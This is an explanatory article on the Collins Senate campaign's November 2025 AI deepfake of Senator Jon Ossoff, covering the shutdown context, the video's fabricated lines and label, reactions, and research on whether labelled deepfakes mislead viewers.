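# The Mike Collins campaign's AI deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff

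## The Georgia Senate race and political deepfakes before November 2025

On 10 November 2025, the US Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, posted a video on X of Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator Collins hoped to unseat. In it, Ossoff appears to shrug off the effects of a government shutdown on farmers and people on food aid. Ossoff never said this; the campaign wrote the lines and used artificial intelligence (AI) to generate his face and voice. In *Video of Senator Jon Ossoff Saying He Voted To Keep Government Shutdown*, a fact-check for Lead Stories, Duke (2025) traced the post to @TeamOverhaulGA, whose profile identifies it as the official team account of the Collins campaign. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, or AJC (2026), later described Collins as the first major Georgia candidate to use an AI deepfake against an opponent.

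The AI ads about Ossoff's spending on hair and makeup, released in September 2026, came from a different group than the Collins video, which is sometimes wrongly dated to that month. Buis (2026), in *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops*, reported that the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, released an ad on 4 September with AI renderings of Ossoff in a beauty salon. A super PAC is an outside group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Election coverage may have added to the confusion about the date. Radcliffe (2026), in *Democrats score early win with Jon Ossoff over Mike Collins in Georgia*, mentioned the Collins video without a date, a few sentences after mentioning an October 2026 debate.

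### The candidates

Ossoff first won his seat in a January 2021 runoff against the Republican senator David Perdue. Both of Georgia's Senate seats went to runoffs that winter, and control of the chamber depended on them (Fortune, 2026). Donald Trump narrowly won the state in the 2024 presidential election, which made Ossoff an obvious target. In the autumn of 2025, reporters routinely called him the most vulnerable Democratic incumbent in the Senate. He kept the seat, defeating Collins on 3 November 2026, according to *Ossoff holds key Georgia Senate seat for Democrats* (Dixon, 2026).

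Collins owns a trucking company and had represented Georgia's 10th Congressional District since 2023. He was not yet the Republican nominee when his campaign posted the video. AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* (2025) listed two likely rivals for the nomination: Buddy Carter, the congressman for the 1st District, and Derek Dooley, a former head football coach at the University of Tennessee. The primary on 19 May 2026 was six months away, and the general election was almost a year away.

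So attacking Ossoff was also a way to compete for Republican primary voters, and the candidates used the shutdown to do it. A month before the deepfake, Collins launched a digital ad that blamed Ossoff for delayed flights and unpaid military families (Briceno, 2025, *Georgia's Mike Collins needles Ossoff in new ad over shutdown's toll*). Carter had a 30-second spot on the same theme, part of a seven-figure statewide campaign, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. On the day of the Ossoff deepfake, Collins also released an ad attacking Dooley for not voting in past elections. The deepfake used a new technique to repeat the earlier shutdown attacks on Ossoff.

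### The shutdown and Ossoff's votes

Part of the federal government shuts down when Congress fails to renew its funding. Congress often extends the deadline with a continuing resolution, a short-term bill that mostly keeps spending at its previous level. The House passed a Republican continuing resolution in September 2025, but such a bill needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Senate Democrats refused to provide the remaining votes and offered their own bill. The shutdown began on 1 October and lasted 42 full days, the longest in US history up to then, according to Ballotpedia's *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs*.

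The main dispute was over health insurance. The Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 health care law, set up marketplaces where people without coverage from an employer can buy a policy, and tax credits pay part of the monthly premium. Enhanced credits were due to expire at the end of 2025. The Democratic bill would have extended the enhanced credits, reversed cuts to Medicaid (the public insurance program for people on low incomes) and limited the White House budget office's power to withhold money that Congress had approved. It failed in seven votes between 19 September and 9 October.

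Ossoff voted for the Democratic bill, which he described in *Sen. Ossoff on Republicans Rejecting Government Funding*, a release from his office, as a vote "to keep the government open" and to prevent steep rises in Georgians' premiums. He had voted against the Republican bill 12 times by 23 October. He gave much the same reason throughout the seven weeks. Late on 9 November, in *Statement from Sen. Ossoff* (2025), he said that premiums would double for 1.4 million Georgians and that nearly half a million could lose their insurance. These figures are projections of what would happen without the credits, and his office later attributed them to KFF, a health policy research organization, in *Georgians Speak Out on Impact of ACA Tax Credits*. Insurers in Georgia requested smaller price increases (19.4 percent for Blue Cross Blue Shield and 43.4 percent for UnitedHealthcare), but a customer who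 loses a credit pays more even if the insurer's price stays the same.

Ossoff broke with his party once, on 23 October, when he and Georgia's other Democratic senator, Raphael Warnock, joined John Fetterman of Pennsylvania in voting for a Republican bill to pay the military and some other federal workers during the shutdown. The bill failed to advance, 54 to 45 (*Ossoff, Warnock break with Democrats on bill to pay essential workers*). Ossoff explained that people who have to come to work should be paid for it (WSB Radio, *Georgia senators split from Democrats on vote to pay federal workers*). Axios' *Cracks emerge in Democrats' unity on government shutdown* (2025) treated the vote as defiance of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Eighteen days later, the Collins campaign's deepfake had Ossoff call Schumer his boss and admit that he could never refuse him.

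The deadlock ended on the night of Sunday 9 November, when seven Democrats and one independent who caucuses with them voted to advance an amended bill that funded the government through January. In return, Senate Republican leader John Thune promised only a December vote on the insurance credits. Both Georgia senators voted no, citing premiums, according to Now Georgia's *Georgia senators oppose bill to reopen government* (2025). The Senate passed the bill 60 to 40 the next day, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), and a roll call from that day in the Congressional Record (2025) lists Ossoff among the 40 who opposed taking it up. The Collins video appeared that Monday and opened with the claim that Ossoff had just voted to keep the government shut, which was a hostile description of a vote he had actually cast.

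The script turns to farmers and food aid because the bill included a full year of funding for the Department of Agriculture. The department runs the federal farm programs and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the monthly benefit that helps low-income households buy food. By late October, widespread stoppages of food assistance had become a real possibility, and the November deal funded SNAP in full. A Republican could therefore say, with some basis, that Ossoff had voted against money for farmers and hungry families. Ossoff accused the president of withholding SNAP benefits. Collins and Carter both voted for the bill when it reached the House on 12 November, and Trump signed it that day.

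### Three kinds of deepfake

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney described deepfakes similarly in a 2019 paper, and the University of Virginia's *Is That Real?* quotes Citron's fear that an attacker might release a fake so close to an election that it spreads before the victim can debunk it. The Collins video came out a year before the vote, which left Ossoff plenty of time to respond. "Deepfake" is a narrower term than "AI-generated ad", which covers any political ad made wholly or partly with generative AI, including ads that imitate nobody.

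Political deepfakes differ in how much their makers invent. Some are synthetic readings of real quotes, in which a person appears to speak words they said or wrote elsewhere. The example closest to the Georgia case is a Republican video of Schumer from October 2025. Others go further and invent the words, as the Collins campaign did for Ossoff. A third kind shows a person in a situation that never happened, sometimes without any speech. Examples include the 2026 salon ad and an AI image, circulated in 2023, of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans came to hate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

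After the Schumer video, Gizmodo concluded that a synthetic reading of a printed quotation is a deepfake by any reasonable definition. Some people would disagree, but Gizmodo's view seems right because whoever animates the quotation has to make up the tone of voice and facial expression.

### Ossoff's warning in 2023

Ossoff described something very like the Collins video two years before it appeared. He sat on the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, which oversees federal election law and held a hearing on AI and elections on 27 September 2023. In the committee's transcript, *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), the chair, Amy Klobuchar, cited the Trump and Fauci image and a fake video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren seemed to say that Republicans should not be allowed to vote. Nearly 200,000 users saw the Warren video within a week. Schumer warned that campaigns might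 soon regularly use "totally fabricated but also totally believable images and footage" of their opponents.

Ossoff distinguished this threat from ordinary political distortion. He asked the committee's senior Republican, Deb Fischer, to imagine an adversary "willfully, knowingly, and with extreme realism, falsely depicting" her making statements she had never made, in a form that viewers could not tell from a genuine recording. He called that the most significant threat under discussion. He meant content intended to deceive the public about what a candidate had said, not opinion or caricature. It is debatable whether the Collins video counts as deception or caricature, since some of its lines are so self-incriminating that no senator would say them on camera.

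Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission, agreed with Ossoff. He argued that the First Amendment protects a candidate who misdescribes an opponent's position, because the candidate is still giving his own opinion. He would also allow clips cut misleadingly from real speeches, because the speaker did say the words and rivals can argue over what they meant. But he would not protect a synthetic image or voice "saying something it never said".

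Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer at TechFreedom, was less sure that a law could follow that line. He told Ossoff that legal fraud generally requires someone to have relied on a falsehood and been harmed by it, and that a ban on deepfakes would presume both. He also questioned why a law should single out AI, pointing out that the 2012 Romney campaign had used none when it cut Barack Obama's "you didn't build that" remark so that Obama seemed to be belittling business owners. When Ossoff pressed him, Cohn accepted that some deceptions cross a line, but he doubted that anyone could write a statute narrow enough to survive in court.

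### The Schumer video of October 2025

The nearest precedent for the Collins video was an ad released on 17 October 2025, in the third week of the shutdown. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, posted the 30-second ad on X and YouTube. In it, an AI-generated Schumer repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins. Schumer had given that quote to the news site Punchbowl News, which published it only as text on 9 October. WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), a report by NPR, reports that he went on to say Democrats had expected health care to become the focal point and had prepared for it, while Republicans had counted on them to give in within a day or two. The ad left that out, and its narrator concluded that Democrats loved the damage the shutdown was doing.

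The NRSC labeled the fake footage "AI GENERATED" in a lower corner, and YouTube added a notice about altered or synthetic content. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, argued that the words were Schumer's own and that video let voters see and hear them. Her defense does not account for the visuals the committee generated. The ad closes on an AI-generated close-up of Schumer grinning widely, according to the Associated Press report that AJC (2025) ran, and that grin could not have come from an interview transcript. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told NPR that the committee could have laid the quote over a photograph, as campaigns often do. He also thought the label was too faint for people scrolling quickly.

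Potter's 2023 distinction does not settle how to judge the Schumer ad. The ad resembles the misleading clips he was willing to tolerate because its words were real, but Schumer never said them on camera or with the expression and tone the ad gave him.

Trump had already posted a profane fake video of Schumer on the eve of the shutdown. In it, an imitation Schumer says that nobody likes Democrats anymore, while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, stands by in a cartoon sombrero. Few viewers could have mistaken that video for a recording, but the NRSC ad looked real enough to worry even reporters at conservative outlets. Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner wrote that the committee had been relying on AI for some time but had not, to his knowledge, made a fake video of an opponent before. He called it a slippery slope. Rodriguez replied to the critics on X, "Adapt & win or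 pearl clutch & lose."

The Collins campaign released its Ossoff video 24 days later. When asked about it, the campaign pointed out that the NRSC and the White House had also made AI videos, AccessWDUN reported. But the NRSC had defended its ad by saying that Schumer really said the words, and the Collins campaign could not make that defense of its Ossoff video.

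## The video of 10 November 2025 and the reaction to it

The fake Ossoff stands nearly still, in a suit with a Senate pin on the lapel, and talks to the viewer. "Hi. It's Sen. Jon Ossoff," he begins. "I just voted to keep the government shut down." He says he has heard that this will hurt farmers but wouldn't know, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." He then says of SNAP recipients, "Don't think they're at my New York or California fundraisers, so who cares?" The political columnist Patricia Murphy quoted these lines in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025) and traced the picture to Ossoff's official Senate portrait. The campaign wrote the script, and software read it aloud in an imitation of Ossoff's voice.

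The text of the post made the same attack in Collins's own name. It said that Schumer thought the shutdown was a good idea and that Ossoff could never say no to "his boss or far-left donors". *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* gives the account's name as Mike Collins War Room, presumably the display name of @TeamOverhaulGA. Campaign staff ran the War Room account. In May 2026 Collins fired one of them over a crude post there about the wife of a Dooley adviser, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Collins fires staffer over ‘despicable and unauthorized’ X post* (2026). So the video was the campaign's own work, and the campaign never claimed otherwise.

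The Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026) described a Collins deepfake, made "this year", in which Ossoff pledges loyalty to Schumer. This is probably the November 2025 video with the wrong year, since the post that carried it referred to Schumer as Ossoff's boss.

### Where it ran

There is no sign that Collins paid to put the video on television, although both reporters and the campaign called it an ad. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* (2025) reported that the campaign had posted it on social media. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1264*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems, records a video shared on the campaign's X account. Neither reported a broadcast or a paid online placement. A small paid promotion on X could have gone unnoticed, but everything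 known about the video fits an ordinary unpaid post.

In a television news segment on the video, Richard Elliot of the Atlanta station WSB-TV told viewers that the figure in it looked like Ossoff and "even sounds a bit like him". The Democratic Party of Georgia later quoted the segment.

The campaign's October ad about the same shutdown, which Fox News described as a graphic, was much more conventional. In it, Collins accused Ossoff, whereas the November video made Ossoff appear to confess.

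### From a portrait to a talking video

The AI Incident Database entry does not name the product used to make the video and lists only "deepfake technology" and "synthetic audio generation technology". By late 2025, though, most programs for making deepfake videos worked in broadly the same way, and a campaign staffer could use them without technical training.

The operator usually creates the voice first, starting by uploading a recording of the target. A senator's floor speeches, hearings and interviews provide hours of suitable audio. A neural network, which is a program that has learned patterns from examples, reduces the recording to a list of numbers describing the voice's distinctive features, such as its pitch, timbre and accent. Because its developers have already trained it on many other speakers, it often needs a minute or less of the new voice. The operator then types in the script,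 and the software predicts how the voice would pronounce each sentence and generates the sound. If a line sounds flat, the operator can generate it again.

Next the operator gives the finished audio and the portrait to an animation program. Such programs learn how faces move during speech by training on large collections of video of people talking. They learn, for example, that the lips close for a "b" or a "p" and round for an "o". For each frame, the program positions the mouth and jaw to match the sound at that instant. It also adds blinks and slight head movements. It then draws about 25 or 30 frames for every second of video, keeping each consistent with the face in the portrait. Many programs draw the frames with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture that fits the instructions. The program also has to make up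 whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as the inside of the mouth or the side of the head when it turns. The operator then only has to trim the clip and add text, including any AI label.

An official portrait suits this method well because it is sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. But one photograph doesn't show how Ossoff moves, so the program has to use movements typical of the people in its training videos. That may be why the result looked stiff to Brian Magerko, a professor of digital media at Georgia Tech. He told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*It’s deepfake season. Here’s how to spot AI in political ads*, 2025) that Ossoff's head barely moves from side to side. Real people shift their posture as they breathe, and their eyes and faces make tiny movements that these programs tend to lose. Magerko thought that anyone "paying attention in the slightest" would see that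 AI had generated the video.

What the campaign paid for the video is not public. The nearest price from Georgia politics dates from 2024, when Brad Thomas, a Republican state representative, played his colleagues a fake recording of two opponents of his bill on election deepfakes. According to Nover's *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia*, Thomas told them the recording had cost about $50 and that $1,000 would have bought one good enough to fool the victim's mother. Those prices were for audio only, but the tools improved quickly over the next year and a half, and Republicans told Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. A reasonable guess is that the Ossoff video cost tens to hundreds of dollars and took a few hours of work.

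### The label

The video carried an AI label, which CBS News described as small and quoted as "the video is AI-generated." On phones, the bigger problem was that the post's caption covered the label in the feed. Murphy had to tap the video to open it full screen, then tap again to clear the caption, before she could read the label. Someone who watched the clip while scrolling past would not have seen the label. AJC reported six months later that critics also found the text barely legible on mobile devices.

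The label's position doesn't show whether the campaign hid it on purpose. Apps routinely lay captions over the lower part of a video, and an editor working on a desktop computer may not notice. However, the campaign could easily have checked the video on a phone and moved the label to the top of the frame.

Accounts also differ on what the label said. CBS News and Murphy both described a notice that AI had made the video. AJC later described a disclaimer "marking it as a spoof", and the state Republican chairman said much the same. The difference matters because a viewer who knows that AI made a video may still assume that the words are genuine. Three weeks earlier, the NRSC had put "AI GENERATED" on a video of Schumer in which the quotation was real.

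### The fake lines and Ossoff's record

The opening line comes closest to the truth, since Ossoff had just voted against taking up the bill that ended the shutdown. But "voted to keep the government shut down" presents the expected effect of that vote as its purpose, though his stated reason was insurance premiums. His vote also didn't keep the government shut down, because the bill had the 60 votes it needed without him.

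The line about farmers is based on farm funding in the bill, but the Collins campaign made up the shrug and the remark about Instagram. Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, has described Ossoff's dealings with farmers quite differently, saying that those in south Georgia can get the senator or his staff on the phone and get help. The Ossoff campaign's *Erick Erickson on Politically Georgia* reproduces the remark. The campaign chose the quotation for its own benefit, but Erickson had no partisan reason to praise Ossoff.

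Much the same is true of SNAP, which the bill also funded. The day before the video appeared, Ossoff had publicly accused the president of withholding SNAP benefits. Even if he was shifting the blame, that accusation is hard to reconcile with "who cares?" The remark about fundraisers in New York and California echoes the post's claim that he answers to far-left donors, and it would have been a routine attack if Collins had made it himself. Politicians of both parties raise money in those states. The post's claim that Ossoff can never refuse Schumer does not fit his October vote to pay essential workers.

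In each case the campaign started from a real vote and invented the motive. Campaigns often guess at their opponents' motives, usually through a narrator, and voters know to treat that as one side's opinion. The deepfake made Ossoff appear to state the motive himself, so the campaign's guess looked like evidence of what he thought.

### Ossoff's pledge and the Democratic response

The Georgia Democratic Party responded first. A spokesperson accused the "low-integrity" Collins of trying to deceive voters, then turned to health insurance, saying he should explain why he supported doubling Georgians' premiums. Ossoff had been making that argument throughout the shutdown.

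The Atlanta Journal-Constitution then asked the leading Senate campaigns to promise not to use deepfakes that "misattribute or fabricate words or actions of their opponents to mislead voters". Only Ossoff's campaign gave a plain yes. The newspaper published the replies on 14 November in *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in*. An Ossoff aide said a candidate would only need to invent an opponent's words if he didn't think he could win on his own, and added, "Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them."

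Ossoff's pledge was narrower than some later accounts suggested. CBS News reported that he had promised not to use "the technology" during the election, but the pledge, which the newspaper had written, covered only deepfakes of opponents that misattribute or fabricate their words or actions in order to mislead. Ossoff could still have used AI to write scripts, generate scenery or make an obvious cartoon of Collins. He could arguably also have animated something Collins really had said, as the NRSC did with Schumer. Ossoff gave up little by agreeing, since he was the victim of the widely discussed deepfake. Still, his rivals could have gained the same good publicity by giving up just as little, and they did not make the pledge.

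After that, his campaign said little about the subject. A spokesperson declined to comment on the video when Reuters asked in March 2026, according to its article *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Ossoff raised the subject again in September 2026 in response to the super PAC's salon ad. According to a rough transcript in Grabien's *Sen. Ossoff on AI-Generated Deepfake of Him in Campaign Ad*, he accused Collins of using deepfakes "to try to lie to voters".

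### Criticism from Republicans

Derek Dooley's campaign objected on electoral grounds, saying that Collins was "shooting himself in the foot". Connor Whitney, a Dooley aide, called the episode a preview of a general election with Collins as the nominee, and the campaign argued that beating Ossoff would take a political outsider and "not AI video distractions". These statements did not commit Dooley to avoiding deepfakes, and he did not give the newspaper the promise it had asked for. Buddy Carter's campaign did not reply.

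Eric Von Haessler, a conservative host on the Atlanta station WSB, objected to the video on moral grounds. He repeatedly called Collins a "dirt bag", and "dirt bag number one" because he expected more to follow. He also suggested that somebody make "the most heinous AI of Mike Collins", reasoning that a candidate who ignores limits can't ask others to respect them. The Democratic Party of Georgia's *Dirt bag number one* collected these remarks. His anger could produce the escalation he was complaining about.

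The party then made its own video, "Dirtbag Deepfake", from clips of Collins's critics on the right. Shelley Wynter, another WSB host, called the deepfake "another misstep" and a sign of the campaign's immaturity. Martha Zoller, a radio host, said none of her listeners had liked it. Jenny Beth Martin, the president of Tea Party Patriots, said she would be offended if somebody did the same to her. The Democratic Party of Georgia (2025) also circulated a letter to the Atlanta newspaper from Alan Foster, a Republican reader. Foster found the deception "abhorrent" and, like Von Haessler, predicted tit-for-tat fabrications.

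The quotations are genuine, and the AJC separately reported the attacks by Von Haessler and by Dooley's campaign. But Democrats chose most of the quotations, and they had good reason to leave out conservatives who laughed at the video or didn't care. The reaction shows that the video made some prominent Republicans uncomfortable, but it is weak evidence of what Republican voters thought. Those voters later made Collins their nominee after a runoff against Dooley.

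### What outside observers said

The political scientists interviewed by WSB-TV (2025) focused on how viewers would respond to the video. Nathan Price of the University of North Georgia called it "the future of negative campaigning" and said that he and the reporter might recognize it as inauthentic, but some people would believe what they saw. Charles Bullock, an emeritus professor at the University of Georgia, suggested that these might be voters who already think the candidate is a scoundrel and now hear him admit it "out of his own mouth". By Bullock's account, the video would mostly harden existing opinions, which would limit how many votes it could change.

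Magerko expected some voters to find the tactic low and turn away from Collins, and others to like a candidate who fights dirty. Jay Bookman, a columnist for the Georgia Recorder, argued in *What's real and what's not these days in Georgia politics?* (2025) that politics had never been especially truthful, but that fake quotes and fake photos had always been out of bounds. He wrote that other campaigns would copy Collins if he suffered no backlash from voters.

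The AI Incident Database also lists the video, under the date 10 November. The entry names Ossoff, the people of Georgia, "epistemic integrity" and "democratic integrity" among those harmed, and classifies the harm as intentional. It is based on two articles, Murphy's column and the CBS News story, so it adds no independent evidence that the video misled anyone. It describes the campaign as having "allegedly" made the video, although nobody disputed this and the campaign publicly defended the video within days.

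### How the Collins campaign defended it

The campaign issued two statements that week. In the first, it said that technology "creates new opportunities to reach and communicate with voters" and that it would be at the forefront of using it to get past "lopsided legacy media coverage" and deliver its message directly. Murphy reported that the campaign offered no apology and had no plans to stop making new fake videos of Ossoff.

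By Friday the Collins campaign was saying it was glad that "our ad got people talking about Jon Ossoff failing Georgians" and would keep using every method the law permitted. Its statement also borrowed the critics' term, promising to expose the "deep fake notion" that Ossoff was anything but a "far-left lackey" for Schumer.

Collins himself was more offhand, calling it "just new technology, a new way to campaign" in a remark that Bookman quoted, and predicting a lot more of it. He told Axios that his team was "doing it just like the White House".

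The complaint was that Ossoff never said the words. Novelty and precedent may explain why a campaign would want to use AI, but they do not address that complaint. An invented quotation in a printed leaflet would have drawn the same one.

### The satire defense

Josh McKoon, the chairman of the Georgia Republican Party, told CBS News that the ad was "clearly labeled as AI-generated satire" and that calling it a deepfake meant to deceive was a "desperate talking point". He said the party stood behind "the creative use of cutting-edge technology" and that Democrats were "terrified of losing power". His defense amounts to a claim that viewers were meant to recognize the video as satire, but it is a deepfake whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

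The script gives him some support. No senator would announce on camera that hungry people don't matter because they don't come to his fundraisers. The lines are written like jokes, and the one about Instagram is a recognizable dig at a young politician from Atlanta. Satirists have long had powerful people make absurd confessions. The campaign also labeled its video, which the law at the time does not seem to have led others to do. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) pointed out that a super PAC soon afterwards released an AI-generated ad in the governor's race with no label. If Magerko is right that the fake is obvious to anyone who looks carefully, the video is less deceptive than its critics feared.

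Magerko nevertheless rejected the defense, saying that parody "requires us to be in on it". When *Saturday Night Live* imitates a Trump ad, the audience knows it is watching comedy. Collins's video appeared among his campaign's ordinary political messages and, Magerko said, had "no wink". An attentive viewer can tell from the account's name that an opponent is behind the video, but not that the opponent is joking.

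Davina Hurt and Ann Skeet, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, went further. In *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (2025), they argued that a sufficiently realistic video of something that never happened is no longer satire but a false representation. They think a disclaimer doesn't repair this because it "merely documents that deception occurred". They overstate the case when they write that voters have no way to know that such images are fabricated, since this video had a label and Ossoff looked visibly stiff in it. Their rule would also condemn a lot of good deadpan comedy. Still, a satirist who uses a lifelike video of a senator has to do more to show that it is a joke than a cartoonist does, because viewers can see that a cartoon is a drawing.

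At least one viewer thought the video was real. Murphy began her column with a call from a friend who asked whether she had seen "that Ossoff video about the shutdown" and was incredulous that Ossoff had said such things. Murphy thought the words were so over the top that it was "not entirely clear" whether the video was authentic. This is one unnamed person in one column, so we can't infer how many others made the same mistake. But it does show that exaggeration that should have revealed the joke could instead make a viewer think Ossoff had said something scandalous. Bullock's scoundrel effect would make that more likely among voters who already disliked Ossoff.

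McKoon's defense therefore depends mostly on the label, but "clearly labeled" is its weakest part. On phones, the caption covered the notice. Viewers could uncover it by tapping twice, but if CBS News quoted the notice correctly, they would have learned only that AI had made the video. The campaign could have settled the matter by putting the word "parody" at the top of the screen.

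## Whether labelled deepfakes mislead viewers

McKoon's satire defense assumes that viewers would recognize the fake, on their own or from the label, and would then not think worse of Ossoff because of it. Researchers have tested these assumptions on other deepfakes. They have also tested whether an AI label hurts the candidate who runs the ad, which matters because Bookman expected other campaigns to copy Collins unless voters punished him.

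### Mistaking a deepfake for a recording

The first experiments used cruder tools than the Collins campaign had, and their results were fairly reassuring. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* describes one in which people watched a BuzzFeed video of a fake Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the whole video, including the part that reveals the fake, and others saw only deceptive excerpts. Those who saw the excerpts were no more likely to believe that Obama had really said it, but they were much more likely to be unsure.

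Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested the common fear that video deceives people better than other formats. In fall 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people a mock Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, a fake audio recording, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds had an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra. The video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the attack ad.

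The same people then tried to identify the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21 percent recognized a short one in which Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent recognized one in which Trump announces his resignation. In general, more people recognized the more sensational fakes. This is the best experimental support for McKoon's position, since a senator saying "who cares?" about people on food aid is closer in sensationalism to Trump resigning than to Clinton discussing taxes. But the clips also differed in quality and setting, so content may not explain the whole gap.

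Video generators have improved a great deal since 2020. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues collected 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, then used seven recent generators to make 2,420 imitations. Each clip was silent and lasted five seconds. Viewers recognized 52.6 percent of these fakes, compared with 74.5 percent and 69.8 percent in two other collections, which consist largely of swapped faces and animated mouths.

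The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, overstates its findings. Viewers called 24 percent of the real clips fake, and they were about twice as likely to call a fake clip fake.

The Collins video, a portrait with a moving mouth, probably has more in common with the two easier collections. As a rough guess, between a quarter and a third of people would have taken it for real if they did about as well on it. People on X could hear the imitation voice, and many Georgians know how Ossoff looks and talks, which should have helped them. But people scrolling through X usually aren't looking for fakes, as participants in a detection test are. A test with more varied material also suggests that spotting fakes has become hard. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) had 87 participants judge 36 clips of nature, film and historical scenes, half of them AI-generated. They were right 60 percent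 of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Researchers at Utah Valley University came closer to ordinary viewing by asking people whether a video was real or synthetic only after it had ended. Nearly 60 percent of those who had watched a deepfake thought it was real and 16 percent identified it as fake, TechBuzz News (2026) reported. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how much deepfakes and authentic videos changed opinions. The most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Magerko, who studies digital media, thought anyone paying the slightest attention would see through the Collins video, but he may have overestimated other viewers.

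### What a label changes

Some viewers can tell that a video is a deepfake without a label. How deepfakes affect these viewers helps show whether labelled ones mislead people, and the findings are not very encouraging.

In 2021, the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and three colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a real political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, sympathizing with the people who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech. Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but they still thought worse of both politicians, Petrova (2026) reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Fact-checks further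 reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician beforehand. Those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma had little room to lower their ratings. Bullock, by contrast, had expected the Ossoff video to work mainly on voters who already thought he was a scoundrel. Both could be true, since ratings already near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further even if opinions harden.

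*Beyond Credibility* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 802 people. The experiment compared a deepfake, a cheapfake (a video altered by simple editing) and a real video placed in a false context. All three showed the same politician and carried the same false message. People rated the deepfake low in credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a lower opinion of the politician.

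In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings far more prominent than the Collins label. In their first two experiments, Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched a one-minute video in which he seems to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating meat. Before the deepfake, some participants read a warning that this particular video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by an explanation of the term. Others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or nothing. A control group in the bribery experiments watched a version in which slot machine noises drown out the confession.

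Everyone then rated the person's guilt and explained the rating. The table shows the share who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general reminder | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe (175 people) | not tested | not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2: bribe (275 people) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
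| 3: eating meat (223 people) | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% | not tested |

Far fewer participants relied on the fake confession when they read the specific warning, but about half still did. Some of them didn't believe the warning, but that doesn't explain every case. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

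False warnings can also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky attached the specific warning to a genuine video of Carter's confession, the share of viewers who found him guilty based on it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. A politician caught on a real recording could therefore benefit from calling it a deepfake.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Carter and the influencer don't exist. Someone who reads that a fictional official appears in a fake video may accept the confession as true within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although none of the written explanations suggested such confusion. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas Georgians had nearly five years of Ossoff's votes and speeches to weigh against the video.

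Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, got much the same result with far larger groups. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, who read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most of them then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness names a local politician as the driver. A warning, shown to some viewers for at least five seconds, said the content was likely to be false. People who read it rated the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who never saw the clip. In the second experiment, a voiceover described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this description removed only about half of the clip's effect, compared with an unwarned group who heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

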